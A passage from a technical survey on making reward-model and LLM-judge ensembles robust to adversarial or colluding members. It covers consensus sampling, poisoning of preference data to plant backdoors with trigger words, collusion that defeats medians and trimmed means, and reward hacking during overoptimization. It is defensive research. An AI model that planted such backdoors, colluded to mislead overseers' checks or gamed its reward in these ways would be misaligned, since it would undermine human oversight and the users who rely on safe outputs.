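Overlap can be tiny for long texts, even between harmless models. Suppose two models write the same content but choose between two phrasings at 100 independent points. One model picks the first phrasing 60% of the time, and the other picks it 40% of the time. Their overlap is 80% for a single choice but only about 4% for the whole text. One adversary could then make a three-model system with five rounds abstain about 89% of the time. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest short, tightly specified answers, or having a small trusted model write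 the final text using hints from larger ones.

The main experiment on a real model used 30 image prompts and three sources, one of which hid a fictitious credit card number in its images. Consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. The test was easy because the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the adversary gave zero probability to every image but its own.

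### Turning reward models into distributions

A reward model does not produce responses, but each one implies the optimal policy described earlier for reinforcement learning with a drift penalty. For member i, the formula in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) is

πᵢ(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(rᵢ(x, y)/λ) / Nᵢ(x)

where π₀ is the original language model, λ is the strength of the drift penalty, and Nᵢ(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A member's offset on the prompt cancels here, as *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves, so members would not need centering, although a member with a wide spread of scores would still imply a more extreme policy than one with a narrow spread.

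Nobody can compute Nᵢ(x) over all possible texts. But in best-of-K selection, a designer could restrict the policies to the K candidates and give each candidate the same starting weight. Both consensus sampling and the median distribution would then be easy to compute.

The choice of λ would strongly affect how often the system gives harmful answers and how often it abstains. In the earlier panel of three, two honest members preferred a safe response to a harmful one by 0.1 and 0.2 points, and an adversary preferred the harmful one by 1 point. With λ = 0.1, the honest members' policies choose the harmful response 27% and 12% of the time, and 35% of the answers from consensus sampling would be harmful. With λ = 0.02, only 0.7% of the answers would be harmful. But a small λ reduces the overlap between honest members' policies. If two honest members each prefer a different harmless candidate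 by 0.2 points, their policies overlap by 24% when λ is 0.1, but by only about 0.01% when λ is 0.02. An adversary could then force the system to abstain almost every time.

The bound also does not protect against shared errors. If all the honest members overrate a harmful response, all their policies favor it, and the average risk of the safest s members is high.

No published experiment appears to have tested consensus sampling on reward models. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant in which models score each candidate instead of reporting probabilities, but does not test it.

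### Reliable Consensus Sampling

That paper is mainly about how colluders can make the algorithm reject more harmless responses. They give those responses a probability of zero, which lowers the average of the s smallest probabilities. The adversary in the three-model example already does this. If the third model were safe, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, a round would succeed 90% of the time instead of 40.5%, and the harmful response would make up 1.1% of the answers instead of 2.5%.

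The proposed remedy, Reliable Consensus Sampling, never abstains. It runs the same R rounds, and if they all fail, it enters a "trace phase". It then keeps up to s of the rejected responses, choosing those with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each one, it adds up the n − s largest probabilities the models give it, and it returns the response with the largest sum.

But n − s is the number of presumed adversaries, so colluders can supply every probability in that sum. In the three-model example with two rounds, the adversary gives C a probability of 1, while the highest probability for either harmless response is 0.60. The trace phase therefore returns C whenever C is among the rejected responses. Overall, Reliable Consensus Sampling returns C 30% of the time, compared with 1.6% for the original algorithm and 34% for picking a model at random.

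The paper nevertheless offers a proof of safety, based on the inequality

risk ≤ R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R × (risk of the trace phase)

It treats the second term as negligible because (1 − Z)^R shrinks exponentially as R grows. But the final guarantee is n times the average risk of the safe models, which requires R to be at most n, so R can grow only if the ensemble does. Suppose three of seven models collude and the four safe ones are identical, the best case for overlap. With s = 4, the colluders can hold Z to about 1/4, so the algorithm reaches the trace phase 13% of the time even with R = 7. Reducing that probability to below one in a million at the same Z would take 49 rounds, and hence 49 models. The proof shows only that Z is positive, which isn't enough to make the term negligible because Z can be arbitrarily small.

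The paper's own simulations also suggest this. In them, the original algorithm abstained most of the time, and it abstains exactly when the new one would enter the trace phase. The published rates imply the following outcomes.

| Outcome | Original | Reliable | Original, with collusion | Reliable, with collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response from a safe model | 20.4% | 82.9% | 1.5% | 67.9% |
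| Response from an adversarial model | 7.8% | 17.1% | 15.6% | 32.1% |
| Abstention | 71.8% | 0% | 83.0% | 0% |

The paper describes the first row as a fivefold improvement in safety, but that figure counts every abstention as unsafe. Responses from adversarial models roughly doubled. Neither row measures harm directly, since an adversarial model can produce a harmless response. The new algorithm may be preferable for ordinary tasks, where a refusal is useless, but the original is better for a designer who would rather pass a doubtful prompt to a person.

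A further version uses feedback: when someone later judges a response unsafe, it excludes from similar tasks the model that gave that response the highest probability. In simulations, about 90% of the models it excluded were unsafe. The improvement depends on a judgment from outside the ensemble.

### Two quality anchors

To measure the shared error that scores alone cannot reveal, Afrin and Shihab use two outside estimates of quality, called anchors, such as an exact-answer checker and a separate reward model. Let e be the error of the ensemble's aggregate score, and let η₁ and η₂ be the errors of the anchors. Comparing the ensemble with each anchor gives apparent errors of e − η₁ and e − η₂. If the three errors are unrelated, then

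Var(e − η₁) = Var(e) + Var(η₁)

Cov(e − η₁, e − η₂) = Var(e)

The covariance is therefore free of the anchors' noise. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, one anchor with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, while two such anchors gave 0.623.

This method relies on an assumption about the anchors instead of an honest majority. It measures the aggregate's error whatever the cause, so it could be accurate even when most of the ensemble is adversarial. But if the ensemble and both anchors make the same error, that error cancels in both comparisons, and the estimated variance is zero. Independent anchors are also hard to find where they would be most useful. When Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as anchors, the models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

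Afrin and Shihab also turn the estimated variance into a guarantee for best-of-K selection. Apart from the average offset on the prompt, the selected response's overstatement is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

√(2v log(K/δ)) + (c/3) log(K/δ)

where v is an upper limit on the variance and c is the largest possible error. Unlike their earlier bound, this one assumes only that errors have a maximum size, and v can come from data. The value of v is the estimated variance plus a margin for sampling error, and the whole guarantee holds only if that margin is large enough.

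On GSM8K, with 80 pairs of responses, the estimated variance was typically 0.017, but the margin was 0.61. None of the 855 bounds they calculated was below the largest possible error. They estimate that shrinking the margin to the size of the variance would take about 100,000 pairs. Even then, the bound would not be useful for 32 candidates, because its second term alone is 4.8 with their settings of c = 2 and δ = 0.025, and no error can exceed 2. With a variance of 0.017, a tighter formula in the same paper gives 2.9, which is still too high.

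### A small trusted sample

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, study what one can learn when only a fraction α of the data is honest. When α is below one half, no method can reliably give a single correct answer, for the same reason that no rule can tolerate half an ensemble being adversarial. But a method can often produce a short list of answers that includes a good one, because adversarial data that resemble the honest data can do only limited harm, and adversarial data that would shift the answer a lot form a separate cluster. About log m trusted data points are then enough to pick out a good answer from a list of m.

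The quality of the list limits the quality of the final choice. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms produced only rough lists, so methods that combined these lists with trusted data also had large errors.

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) applies the idea to people who rate items, a setting close to that of a reward ensemble. Most of the raters may be adversaries who collude and know how the reliable ones behave. Reliable raters roughly agree about which items are best, so they form a cluster containing at least a fraction α of all raters. There can be at most 1/α separate clusters of that size. A manager rates some items and finds the cluster that agrees best with those ratings.

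To find items whose average quality is within ε of the best fraction β, the manager needs a number of ratings of order

log(1/(αβε)) / (βε²)

For α = 0.3 and β = ε = 0.1, this is about 5,800 times an unspecified constant, and it does not grow with the number of items. Reliable raters may be harsh or lenient, but the proof requires their errors to be independent. Shared blind spots violate this assumption, and they also weaken a majority vote.

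An ensemble of seven is small enough to test every member directly. Suppose one member is always right, and the other six are adversaries that err independently on some fraction of comparisons. A designer tests each member on random comparisons with known answers and discards any that makes a mistake. The following numbers of comparisons give at least a 95% chance of discarding all six adversaries.

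| Adversaries' error rate | Trusted comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 25% | 17 |
| 1% | 477 |
| 0.1% | 4,786 |

Doubling the number of adversaries adds only two or three comparisons to the first row. Subtle misalignment takes many more comparisons to detect, and if the errors depend on a trigger that never appears in the trusted sample, no number of comparisons will reveal them. The adversaries also must not know which responses the designer will check. In the method of Steinhardt and colleagues, the manager rates items only after all the raters have submitted their ratings. A designer could also learn weights for the members from later outcomes, but rare errors would cause the same problem there.

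With some trusted data, very few evaluators need to be honest if the total number is enormous. In *A Data Prism*, Meister and Valiant (2017) consider evaluators who each give yes-or-no verdicts on r random items. If honest evaluators err with probability p, an algorithm can recover the true answers to almost all items when the honest fraction exceeds 1/(2 − 2p)^r. With ten items each and no errors, that is just over one evaluator in 1,024. Any ten items have 1,024 possible patterns of answers, and the honest evaluators push the correct pattern above its share under random guessing. At least one wrong pattern must then fall below that share, so the algorithm can rule it out. A constant number of trusted answers resolves the remaining uncertainty. But the number of evaluators must exceed the number of items raised to the power r. For 100 items and r = 10, this is 10²⁰ evaluators, so the result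 has no direct use for a panel of seven.

### Consistency alarms

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) proposes a check that needs no trusted answers. The user sets a minimum accuracy for the judges. A program then checks whether any possible answer key would let all the judges meet that minimum, given how often they agree and disagree. If none would, at least one judge must be below the minimum. Because this is a logical deduction, the check raises no false alarms as long as the questions have right answers.

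The paper's example uses 25 pairs of responses from MT-Bench, a benchmark for chatbots. Two graders, GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's authors, each chose A, B or a tie for every pair. They disagreed on nine pairs. At most one grader can be right about each of these, so the two made at least nine errors between them. If the user requires each grader to get at least 21 of the 25 right, the two graders are allowed at most eight errors together, so nine errors set off the alarm. If the requirement is 20, ten errors are allowed and there is no alarm.

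Corrada-Emmanuel instead requires each grader to be more than 50% accurate on each of the three verdicts and reports that no answer key meets this requirement, but the published counts are consistent with one that does.

| GPT-4's verdict | Panel's verdict | Pairs | Possible right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3 | A |
| A | B | 2 | A |
| B | B | 10 | B |
| Tie | A | 1 | B |
| Tie | B | 6 | B for 4, tie for 2 |
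| Tie | Tie | 3 | Tie |

With this key, GPT-4 is right on all five As, 10 of 15 Bs and all five ties, while the panel is right on three of five As, 14 of 15 Bs and three of five ties. The alarm should therefore not go off. The error does not affect the general method, but it shows that an alarm may need much more disagreement to go off than one would expect.

The method makes no assumption about how many judges are honest, but it cannot identify which judge is at fault. A single adversary can set off the alarm by disagreeing with everyone, and colluders can avoid it by agreeing with the honest judges' mistakes. In a companion paper, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025), Corrada-Emmanuel notes that when experts agree completely, no evaluation of them can be ruled out, so they could all be perfect or all be wrong.

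Outside evidence can help when a panel's consensus is wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* describes a system that challenges the consensus with retrieved counter-evidence. The challenges changed 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones, so most wrong answers stayed the same.

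## Experiments with deliberately corrupted members

Researchers have deliberately corrupted ensemble members in two ways. Some poison a model's training data, which shows how much bad data it takes to create an adversarial member. Others overwrite the scores of working models, which shows how much damage bad scores do under different aggregation rules.

### How much poisoned data it takes

Studies from 2024 found that corrupting a small share of the preference data was enough to manipulate a model. According to *SAFER* (2025), Pathmanathan and colleagues planted harmful backdoors by poisoning as little as 0.5% of the preference data used in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Wu and colleagues manipulated models by reversing only 0.3% of the labels. *GREAT* reports that earlier attacks on reward models and tuned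 language models poisoned 1% to 5% of the data. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an attack in which reversed labels made a tuned model give unusually long answers whenever a prompt started with a trigger word.

The backdoor in *GREAT* also responded to angry phrasings that did not appear in the poisoned data, so a search for known trigger phrases would miss it. Tests of defenses often use cruder attacks. *TPO* (2026), which proposes a more robust form of DPO, reverses 10% to 40% of the training pairs and measures average accuracy on clean comparisons. A narrow backdoor would barely change that average.

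Theoretical work seems to contradict the low figures. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), Nika and colleagues study how few comparisons an attacker can add and still make training produce a chosen policy. Yang, Xu and Lai summarize the result in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026): the attacker needs many poisoned comparisons, and the number grows in proportion to the size of the original data set.

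Yang and colleagues prove a related lower limit on the number of labels an attacker must change when the attacker can only reverse existing labels. In their simplified version of DPO, each reversal shifts the gradient of the training loss by at most 2β, where β is a setting of the training method. The attacker has to cancel the gradient that the clean data produce at the target policy, which takes at least G/(2β) reversals if that gradient has length G.

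G is mainly a sum over all the comparisons, so it roughly doubles when the data set doubles and the mix of comparisons stays the same. Both theoretical results therefore describe a share of the data, as the experiments do. Half a percent is 50 comparisons out of 10,000 but 5,000 out of a million, so a bigger data set makes the attack more work but does not rule it out.

G also depends on the attacker's target policy. It is zero if clean data would produce that policy anyway, and Yang and colleagues note that it is typically small if the target is close to the policy clean data would produce. A backdoor that changes behavior on a few rare prompts is close in this sense, which may be why small shares sufficed in the experiments.

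### Counting adversaries after a poisoning attack

These results affect how many adversaries, f, a designer should assume. Suppose seven reward models learn from the same 70,000 comparisons and differ only in their random seeds. An attacker who poisons 350 of those comparisons, or 0.5%, corrupts the training data of all seven models. The designer may have planned for one or two bad members, but f could be seven, in which case no aggregation rule helps.

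If the members train on disjoint parts of the data, each poisoned comparison reaches only one of them, which limits an attacker who can poison very few comparisons. But randomly dividing the data into seven parts of 10,000 comparisons puts about 50 of the 350 poisoned comparisons in each part, which is still 0.5%. If whether the attack works depends on the poisoned share, all seven members can still fail.

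Dividing the data by source is safer. Suppose all 350 poisoned comparisons come from one annotator, and the designer assigns each annotator's work to a single member. One member then has 3.5% poisoned data and the other six have none, so f is 1, which a median of seven can tolerate. The attacker would have to pose as several annotators to poison the data of more members.

The drawback is that each member learns the preferences of different people, so honest members disagree more. *Vision Paper* (2026), which discusses training spread over many organizations, gives an example that neither Krum nor the median can resolve. A community that genuinely distrusts medical institutions and an attacker who spreads medical misinformation could send indistinguishable updates. The paper suggests comparing updates with those of a few trusted participants, but says this would only make attacks harder, not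 prevent them.

### Certificates from disjoint training data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) trains classifiers on disjoint data to guarantee that inserting or deleting one training record changes at most one classifier's vote. A fixed rule assigns each record to one part of the data, one classifier trains on each part, and the classifiers vote. The assignment of a record must not depend on the other records, because otherwise a single insertion could reshuffle all the parts.

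If nine reward models trained this way vote 8 to 1 for a safe response over a harmful one, three poisoned records can at worst reduce the vote to 5 to 4, so the safe response still wins. A fourth could reverse the result. In general, a lead of L votes withstands fewer than L/2 insertions or deletions, whatever the records contain. The certificate guarantees only that the poison did not change the vote, so a certified vote can still be wrong if the members would have made the same mistake after training on clean data.

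On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted training images, or about 0.8% of the 60,000 in the training set. On CIFAR-10, they could certify half against nine inserted images, or about 0.02% of 50,000. The CIFAR-10 percentage is far below the shares used in successful attacks on preference data.

Stronger certificates require more members, which leaves less training data for each. With 10,000 comparisons, certifying even a unanimous vote against 50 poisoned ones (0.5%) requires 101 members with about 99 comparisons each.

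The loss of accuracy varies by task. Wang (2026), in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, trained five classifiers on different amounts of data and combined them by majority vote. With 100 training records instead of 2,000, the share of attacks the vote detected fell from 97.7% to 91.4% on one network-intrusion data set and from 95.3% to 94.4% on another. In credit card fraud, detection fell only from 80.4% to 79.8%.

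Rare dangers are a particular problem. If only 20 comparisons in the data set illustrate a danger, and the designer divides the data at random among 20 members, about 36% of the members will have no example of it.

Smaller training sets also make honest members disagree more. If their errors come mainly from limited data, splitting the data seven ways multiplies the spread of their scores by about √7, or 2.6. The error bounds for robust rules are proportional to this spread, so training members on disjoint data can reduce the number of adversaries but let each one distort the combined score more.

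*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies the method to preference data. It splits Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset into 20 parts and tunes a copy of a small language model on each. The copies then write a response together by voting on each token. With one poisoned record, the basic method could certify 20 to 26 tokens, or roughly a sentence, but only 8 in other conditions. Even a unanimous vote of the 20 copies is certain to survive only nine poisoned records.

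The task would be easier for an ensemble of reward models, because choosing between two finished responses takes one vote instead of one per token. But the certificate covers only the preference data, so poisoned data used to train the shared base model could still affect every member.

### Faulty scores in panels of judges

*RoPoLL* tests aggregation rules on real judges with deliberately added faults. The judges were thirteen language models with 4 to 675 billion parameters, which scored responses from three data sets.

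| Data set | Items | What the judges score | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer 2 | 1,000 | five attributes, 0 to 4 | trained human annotators |
| HelpSteer 3 | 100 | difference between two responses, −4 to 4 | human preferences |
| UltraFeedback | 1,000 | four attributes, 1 to 5 | GPT-4 |

(The full text also gives 2,017 items for HelpSteer 3, but its description of the published data and the workshop version both give 100.)

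*RoPoLL* tested four panels of three judges each, with 21 to 89 billion parameters in total. For every item, it randomly replaced each judge's scores with faulty ones, independently of the other judges, at rates from 0% to 50%. It then compared the mean, the median of each attribute and the geometric median by their root-mean-square error against the reference labels.

| Fault | Replacement scores | Error of mean | Error of geometric median |
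|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed | far above the scale, with enormous random swings | about 4,951 | about 9.2 |
| Cross-attribute | 0 or the maximum, at random for each attribute | about 1.45 | 1.18 |
| Zeros | 0 for every attribute | within 0.3 of the other | within 0.3 of the other |
| Inverted | the maximum minus the true score | within 0.3 of the other | within 0.3 of the other |

The heavy-tailed figures are for the largest panel on HelpSteer 2 at a 40% fault rate. The cross-attribute figures are for a 38-billion-parameter panel on the same data at a 30% fault rate. The comparison for zeros and inverted scores covers the largest panel at all fault rates.

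The first row shows how badly the mean can fail, but it is a poor guide to practical risk. The random swings follow a Cauchy distribution, which has no finite mean or variance, so the figure of 4,951 depends heavily on a few of the largest draws. HelpSteer 2 scores run from 0 to 4, so an error of 9.2 is also useless. A simple range check would have caught most of these faults. If the system moved each out-of-range score to the nearest end of the scale, one faulty judge in three could shift the mean by at most 1.33 points.

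The geometric median's error is large because two of the three judges often fail at once. If each judge fails independently at rate r, at least two fail with probability 3r² − 2r³.

| Fault rate | Items on which most of the panel is faulty |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 10.4% |
| 30% | 21.6% |
| 40% | 35.2% |
| 50% | 50.0% |

*RoPoLL* acknowledges that two corrupted judges out of three break the geometric median, so at the higher corruption rates the experiment largely tests what happens after the breakdown point.

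Under cross-attribute faults, the geometric median's error was about 19% lower than the mean's for the same three judges. It also did better than taking the median of each attribute separately. A score of 0 or 4 can be plausible for any single attribute, so only the combination of scores reveals the fault. The geometric median treats each judge's scores as one point, so it can respond to the combination. This advantage disappears with ordinary reward models, which give only a single score.

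The same 38-billion-parameter panel also had a lower error than a single 675-billion-parameter judge, 1.18 compared with 1.55. But the experiment had also replaced 30% of the large judge's scores, and a single judge has no other members' scores to offset the replaced ones.

### Random faults and fixed adversaries

*RoPoLL* attributes the small differences under zeros and inverted scores to these faults leaving the mean roughly unchanged. This explanation is incomplete, because a zero lowers the mean whenever the true score is above zero. The random placement of the faults probably matters more.

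Suppose the true score is always 3, and three judges report it correctly except when a fault makes one of them report 0. The following two cases have the same average number of faults.

| Where the zeros occur | Error of mean | Error of median |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed judge, on every item | 1.00 | 0 |
| Each judge independently, one-third of the time | 1.29 | 1.53 |

When the same judge is always the faulty one, the median removes its influence completely. When faults occur at random, two or more judges fail together on 26% of the items, and the median drops to 0 on those items. The mean is wrong more often but by less, so its root-mean-square error is lower. *RoPoLL*'s design can therefore understate how well a median handles a fixed minority of bad members, which is the case Byzantine proofs cover.

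Without planted faults, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's, and the median increase was 0.9%. A control experiment replaced judges' scores with the true score plus moderate random noise. All three rules became more accurate as more scores were replaced, and the mean was slightly more accurate than the other two. The judges' real errors were evidently worse than the added noise, and robust rules offer no advantage when errors are random and unbiased.

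*RoPoLL* also varied the panel from one to four judges and found little improvement beyond three. It recommends using about three judges when they are as correlated as these. That may be right for accuracy, but two colluding judges can control a panel of three. A median tolerates one adversary in a panel of three or four and two in a panel of five, which the experiment did not test.

### Weights learned from outcomes

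Wang tests fixed adversaries in a larger ensemble of ten members. The members are classifiers rather than reward models, and they estimate the probability of an event such as a network attack. Adversarial members always report a low probability to prevent detection. The table gives the false-negative rate, the share of real events that the ensemble misses.

| Adversaries among 10 | Learned weights | Trimmed mean | Median |
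|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.087 | 0.130 | 0.124 |
| 1 | 0.122 | 0.158 | 0.152 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.215 | 0.194 |
| 3 | 0.180 | 0.314 | 0.276 |
| 5 | 0.646 | 0.845 | 0.926 |

The median's false-negative rate more than doubles with three adversaries, although its breakdown point is five. When three of the ten members always score lowest, the median is the average of the second- and third-lowest honest scores, so the ensemble detects an event only if nearly all the honest members do. With five adversaries, the median is the average of an adversarial score near zero and the lowest honest score, so it will rarely be high enough to raise an alarm.

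After each outcome, the method checks whether the ensemble's decision would have been better or worse without a given member, and adjusts that member's weight accordingly. The learned weights gave the lowest false-negative rate at every number of adversaries. Part of this advantage comes from better accuracy in general, since the learned weights already did better with no adversaries. Their false-negative rate also roughly doubled with three adversaries.

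Learned weights performed much better in a second experiment in the same paper, which used NSL-KDD, a standard network-intrusion data set. When five of ten members always reported a low probability, learned weights missed only 1.6% of attacks, while the trimmed mean missed 21.6% and the median 26.8%. When six of ten members inverted their answers, learned weights missed 1.7% of attacks and the other two rules both missed 97.3%. Outcomes can therefore expose an adversarial majority, as a small trusted sample can. But the size of the benefit remains uncertain, because against five adversaries of the same type, learned weights failed 64.6% of the time in the first experiment and 1.6% in the second.

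All three methods missed every attack in the second experiment when six of ten members always reported a low probability. This may be because a member loses weight only when removing it would change the ensemble's decision. Suppose the ensemble raises an alarm if the average exceeds 0.5. During an attack, four honest members report 0.95 and six colluders report 0.01. The average is 0.39, and removing any one colluder raises it only to 0.43, so no colluder loses weight. With five colluders, the average is 0.48, and removing one raises it to 0.53, which would trigger the alarm, so the colluder loses weight. This would explain the sudden failure at six, though not why the weights were effective against six members that inverted their answers.

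Learned weights can also give a few members most of the influence. Another of Wang's experiments combined four conventional classifiers with four differently prompted versions of a DeepSeek language model, none of them adversarial. The method gave one language-model prompt 40% of the weight and one classifier 29%, while four members got none. If those two members were later corrupted, they would control about 70% of the weight. With a median of all eight members, two adversaries could not move the result outside the range of the honest members' scores.

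Using this method with reward models would require regular feedback on outcomes, such as human judgments of the responses the ensemble selected. These judgments are expensive, and they would seldom expose an adversarial member that errs only on rare prompts.

### Krum, trimmed mean and coordinated attacks

No published experiment appears to have tested Krum or the trimmed mean on reward models with adversarial members. Eisenstein and colleagues tested the median on five reward models, but all five were honest. *RoPoLL* reports results for the trimmed mean only on simulated scores, where removing half as many scores as were corrupt still left a lasting error. Its panels of three were too small to test either rule well. For single scores, removing the highest and lowest of three leaves the median, and Krum's guarantee requires at least five members for one adversary.

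The closest evidence comes from federated learning, in which participants train on their own data and send model updates to a server. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), the aggregation rule Krum selected a malicious participant's update in 34 of 40 rounds, and the resulting model had very low accuracy, which is easy to notice.

*Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the median and trimmed mean were also vulnerable to poisoning. It notes that the trimmed mean discards outlying parameters one at a time and cannot exclude a participant's whole update. In a reward ensemble, the trimmed mean would likewise discard a colluder's extreme scores but still count its ordinary-looking scores on other responses. These results are a reason for caution about Krum, but the aggregation rules may rank differently when an ensemble scores each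 response only once.

A more important gap is that neither *RoPoLL* nor Wang tests a coordinated attack, in which a coalition chooses a particular kind of bad response and adjusts its scores to those of the honest members. The planted faults in *RoPoLL* are random for each item and judge, and Wang's adversaries follow simple fixed rules.

Coordination can make a large difference. Suppose seven members vote between a safe and a harmful response, and each honest member independently has a 20% chance of choosing the harmful one.

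| Members | Harmful response wins |
|---|---|
| Seven honest | 3.3% |
| Five honest, two voting at random | 9.6% |
| Five honest, two always voting for the harmful response | 26.3% |

Two colluding members with a shared target multiply the failure rate by eight, whereas an experiment with random faults would suggest that two bad members only triple it.

*RoPoLL* reports the average error of scores, which does not determine which response wins. Even on HelpSteer 3, where the judges compare two responses, it measures the error in the size of the difference. The lowest error there under cross-attribute faults is 1.85 on a scale from −4 to 4, but how often the panel preferred the wrong response cannot be calculated from it.

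A more direct test would choose the colluding members in advance, give them access to the honest scores, and let them promote one class of bad response while keeping their own scores within the honest range. It would then count how often each aggregation rule selects such a response from K candidates. A small version of this test could use *RoPoLL*'s published data without rerunning any models. The data include scores from all 13 judges on 100 response pairs from HelpSteer 3, and 13 members are just enough for Krum's guarantee to cover five adversaries.

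## Experiments that optimize a model against an ensemble

The experiments below train a language model, the policy, against an ensemble in which no member was made adversarial. Training shifts the policy toward the responses that score highest, including those the ensemble overrates. This can have the same effect as an adversarial member that adjusts its scores to the responses, even though here it is the responses that change, because an honest member that overrates a response does as much harm as an adversary that overrates it.

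The usual sign of trouble is overoptimization, in which the ensemble's score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls.

### Simulated preferences

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of ensembles as a defense against overoptimization in language models. Detecting overoptimization requires the true reward, so the study used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. This model labeled the comparisons used to train much smaller reward models, then scored the responses that those models rated highly. In some experiments, Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels because human annotators disagree at about that rate.

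Each ensemble had five members that learned from the same data and differed only in their random seeds. The study compared three aggregation rules:

- the mean
- the minimum, which it calls worst-case optimization
- the mean minus w times the variance of the members' scores, where w sets the strength of the penalty for disagreement

In best-of-K selection with up to 12,500 candidates, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models improved on the average single model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing variance did not lead to overoptimization at any K, but taking the mean did when the labels were noisy.

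Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not stop it until Coste and colleagues added a small penalty (weight 0.01) on drift from the original model. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final reward. Ensembles of four did clearly better than ensembles of three, but a fifth member added little.

With noisy labels, the variance among ensemble members grew about 2.5 times during training when the policy optimized the mean, but only about 20% under the variance penalty. Optimizing the mean evidently leads the policy to responses that some members overrate and others do not.

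### Human preferences and shared errors

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data to build two kinds of ensemble. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. A "pretrain ensemble" combines five reward models that each started from a different pretrained model, while the members of a "fine-tune ensemble" share one pretrained model and differ only in their fine-tuning.

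All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary data, but they disagreed when used to select outputs. When two of the largest models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 26% of the time if they did not.

The table gives win rates for the largest reward models, which have 3 billion parameters. A win means that an even larger reward model scored the selected response above one from the original policy. Each summary is the best of 64 samples, and each dialogue response is the best of 32.

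| Rule | Summaries, pretrain | Summaries, fine-tune | Dialogue, pretrain | Dialogue, fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.0% | 87.3% | 81.6% | 80.5% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 87.2% | 79.7% | 78.8% |
| Median | 88.9% | 86.7% | 79.8% | 79.0% |
| Minimum | 88.3% | 86.8% | 79.2% | 78.8% |

Single reward models averaged 85.3% on summaries and 77.9% on dialogue. For summaries, the choice of members mattered more than the aggregation rule, since even the minimum of a pretrain ensemble did better than the mean of a fine-tune ensemble. For dialogue, the mean beat the other rules by about two points, while varying the members' pretraining added only about one point. Eisenstein and colleagues judged the minimum inferior overall.

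Reinforcement learning with the smallest reward models (220 million parameters) produced much larger differences. The next table gives the average reward on dialogue, measured by the larger model, at two strengths of the drift penalty.

| Reward during training | Penalty 0.05 | Penalty 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tune ensemble, mean | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Fine-tune ensemble, median | 1.45 | 0.15 |
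| Fine-tune ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Pretrain ensemble, median | 1.66 | 1.17 |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Halving the penalty lets the policy optimize harder, which lowers the reward in every row. Fine-tune ensembles lose nearly all their advantage over the original policy under every aggregation rule, while pretrain ensembles keep more of theirs.

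Even pretrain ensembles shared errors. About 8% of the dialogue answers in the preference data were lists, but after training against the mean of a pretrain ensemble, the share rose to roughly 50%. Training against three of the five members individually had the same result, so a majority of the ensemble seems to have favored lists. In that case, a median would not have helped. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary is less likely to contradict the source.

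### Why the two studies differ

Both studies found that ensembles help, but only Coste and colleagues practically eliminated overoptimization with them. One reason is the kind of error in the data. Randomly reversed labels do not favor any style, so they don't push the members toward the same errors. Human preferences do contain regularities, such as annotators' slight preference for longer summaries, which optimization exaggerated. The lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so they have a different origin. The members seem to have extrapolated in the same way beyond their training data.

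The experiments also differ in how they measure success. In the simulation, the gold model's scores are correct by definition, so if it overrates lists, a policy that writes more lists counts as an improvement. The larger reward model in the Eisenstein study has a similar weakness, since it learned from the same preferences as the ensemble. A separate language-model judge, not trained on those preferences, detected more reward hacking.

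Reward model size may explain the disagreement about cautious rules. Coste and colleagues obtained their main results with 44-million-parameter reward models, whose individual errors are probably large. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that cautious rules did slightly better than the mean on summaries when the reward models were small, and they suggest that variance among ensemble members matters more when reward models are small.

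### Later tests of cautious rules

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) defends using the ensemble's minimum reward by arguing that underrating a response is safer than overrating it. A policy that misses one good direction may still find another, but following an overrated one can lead to reward hacking.

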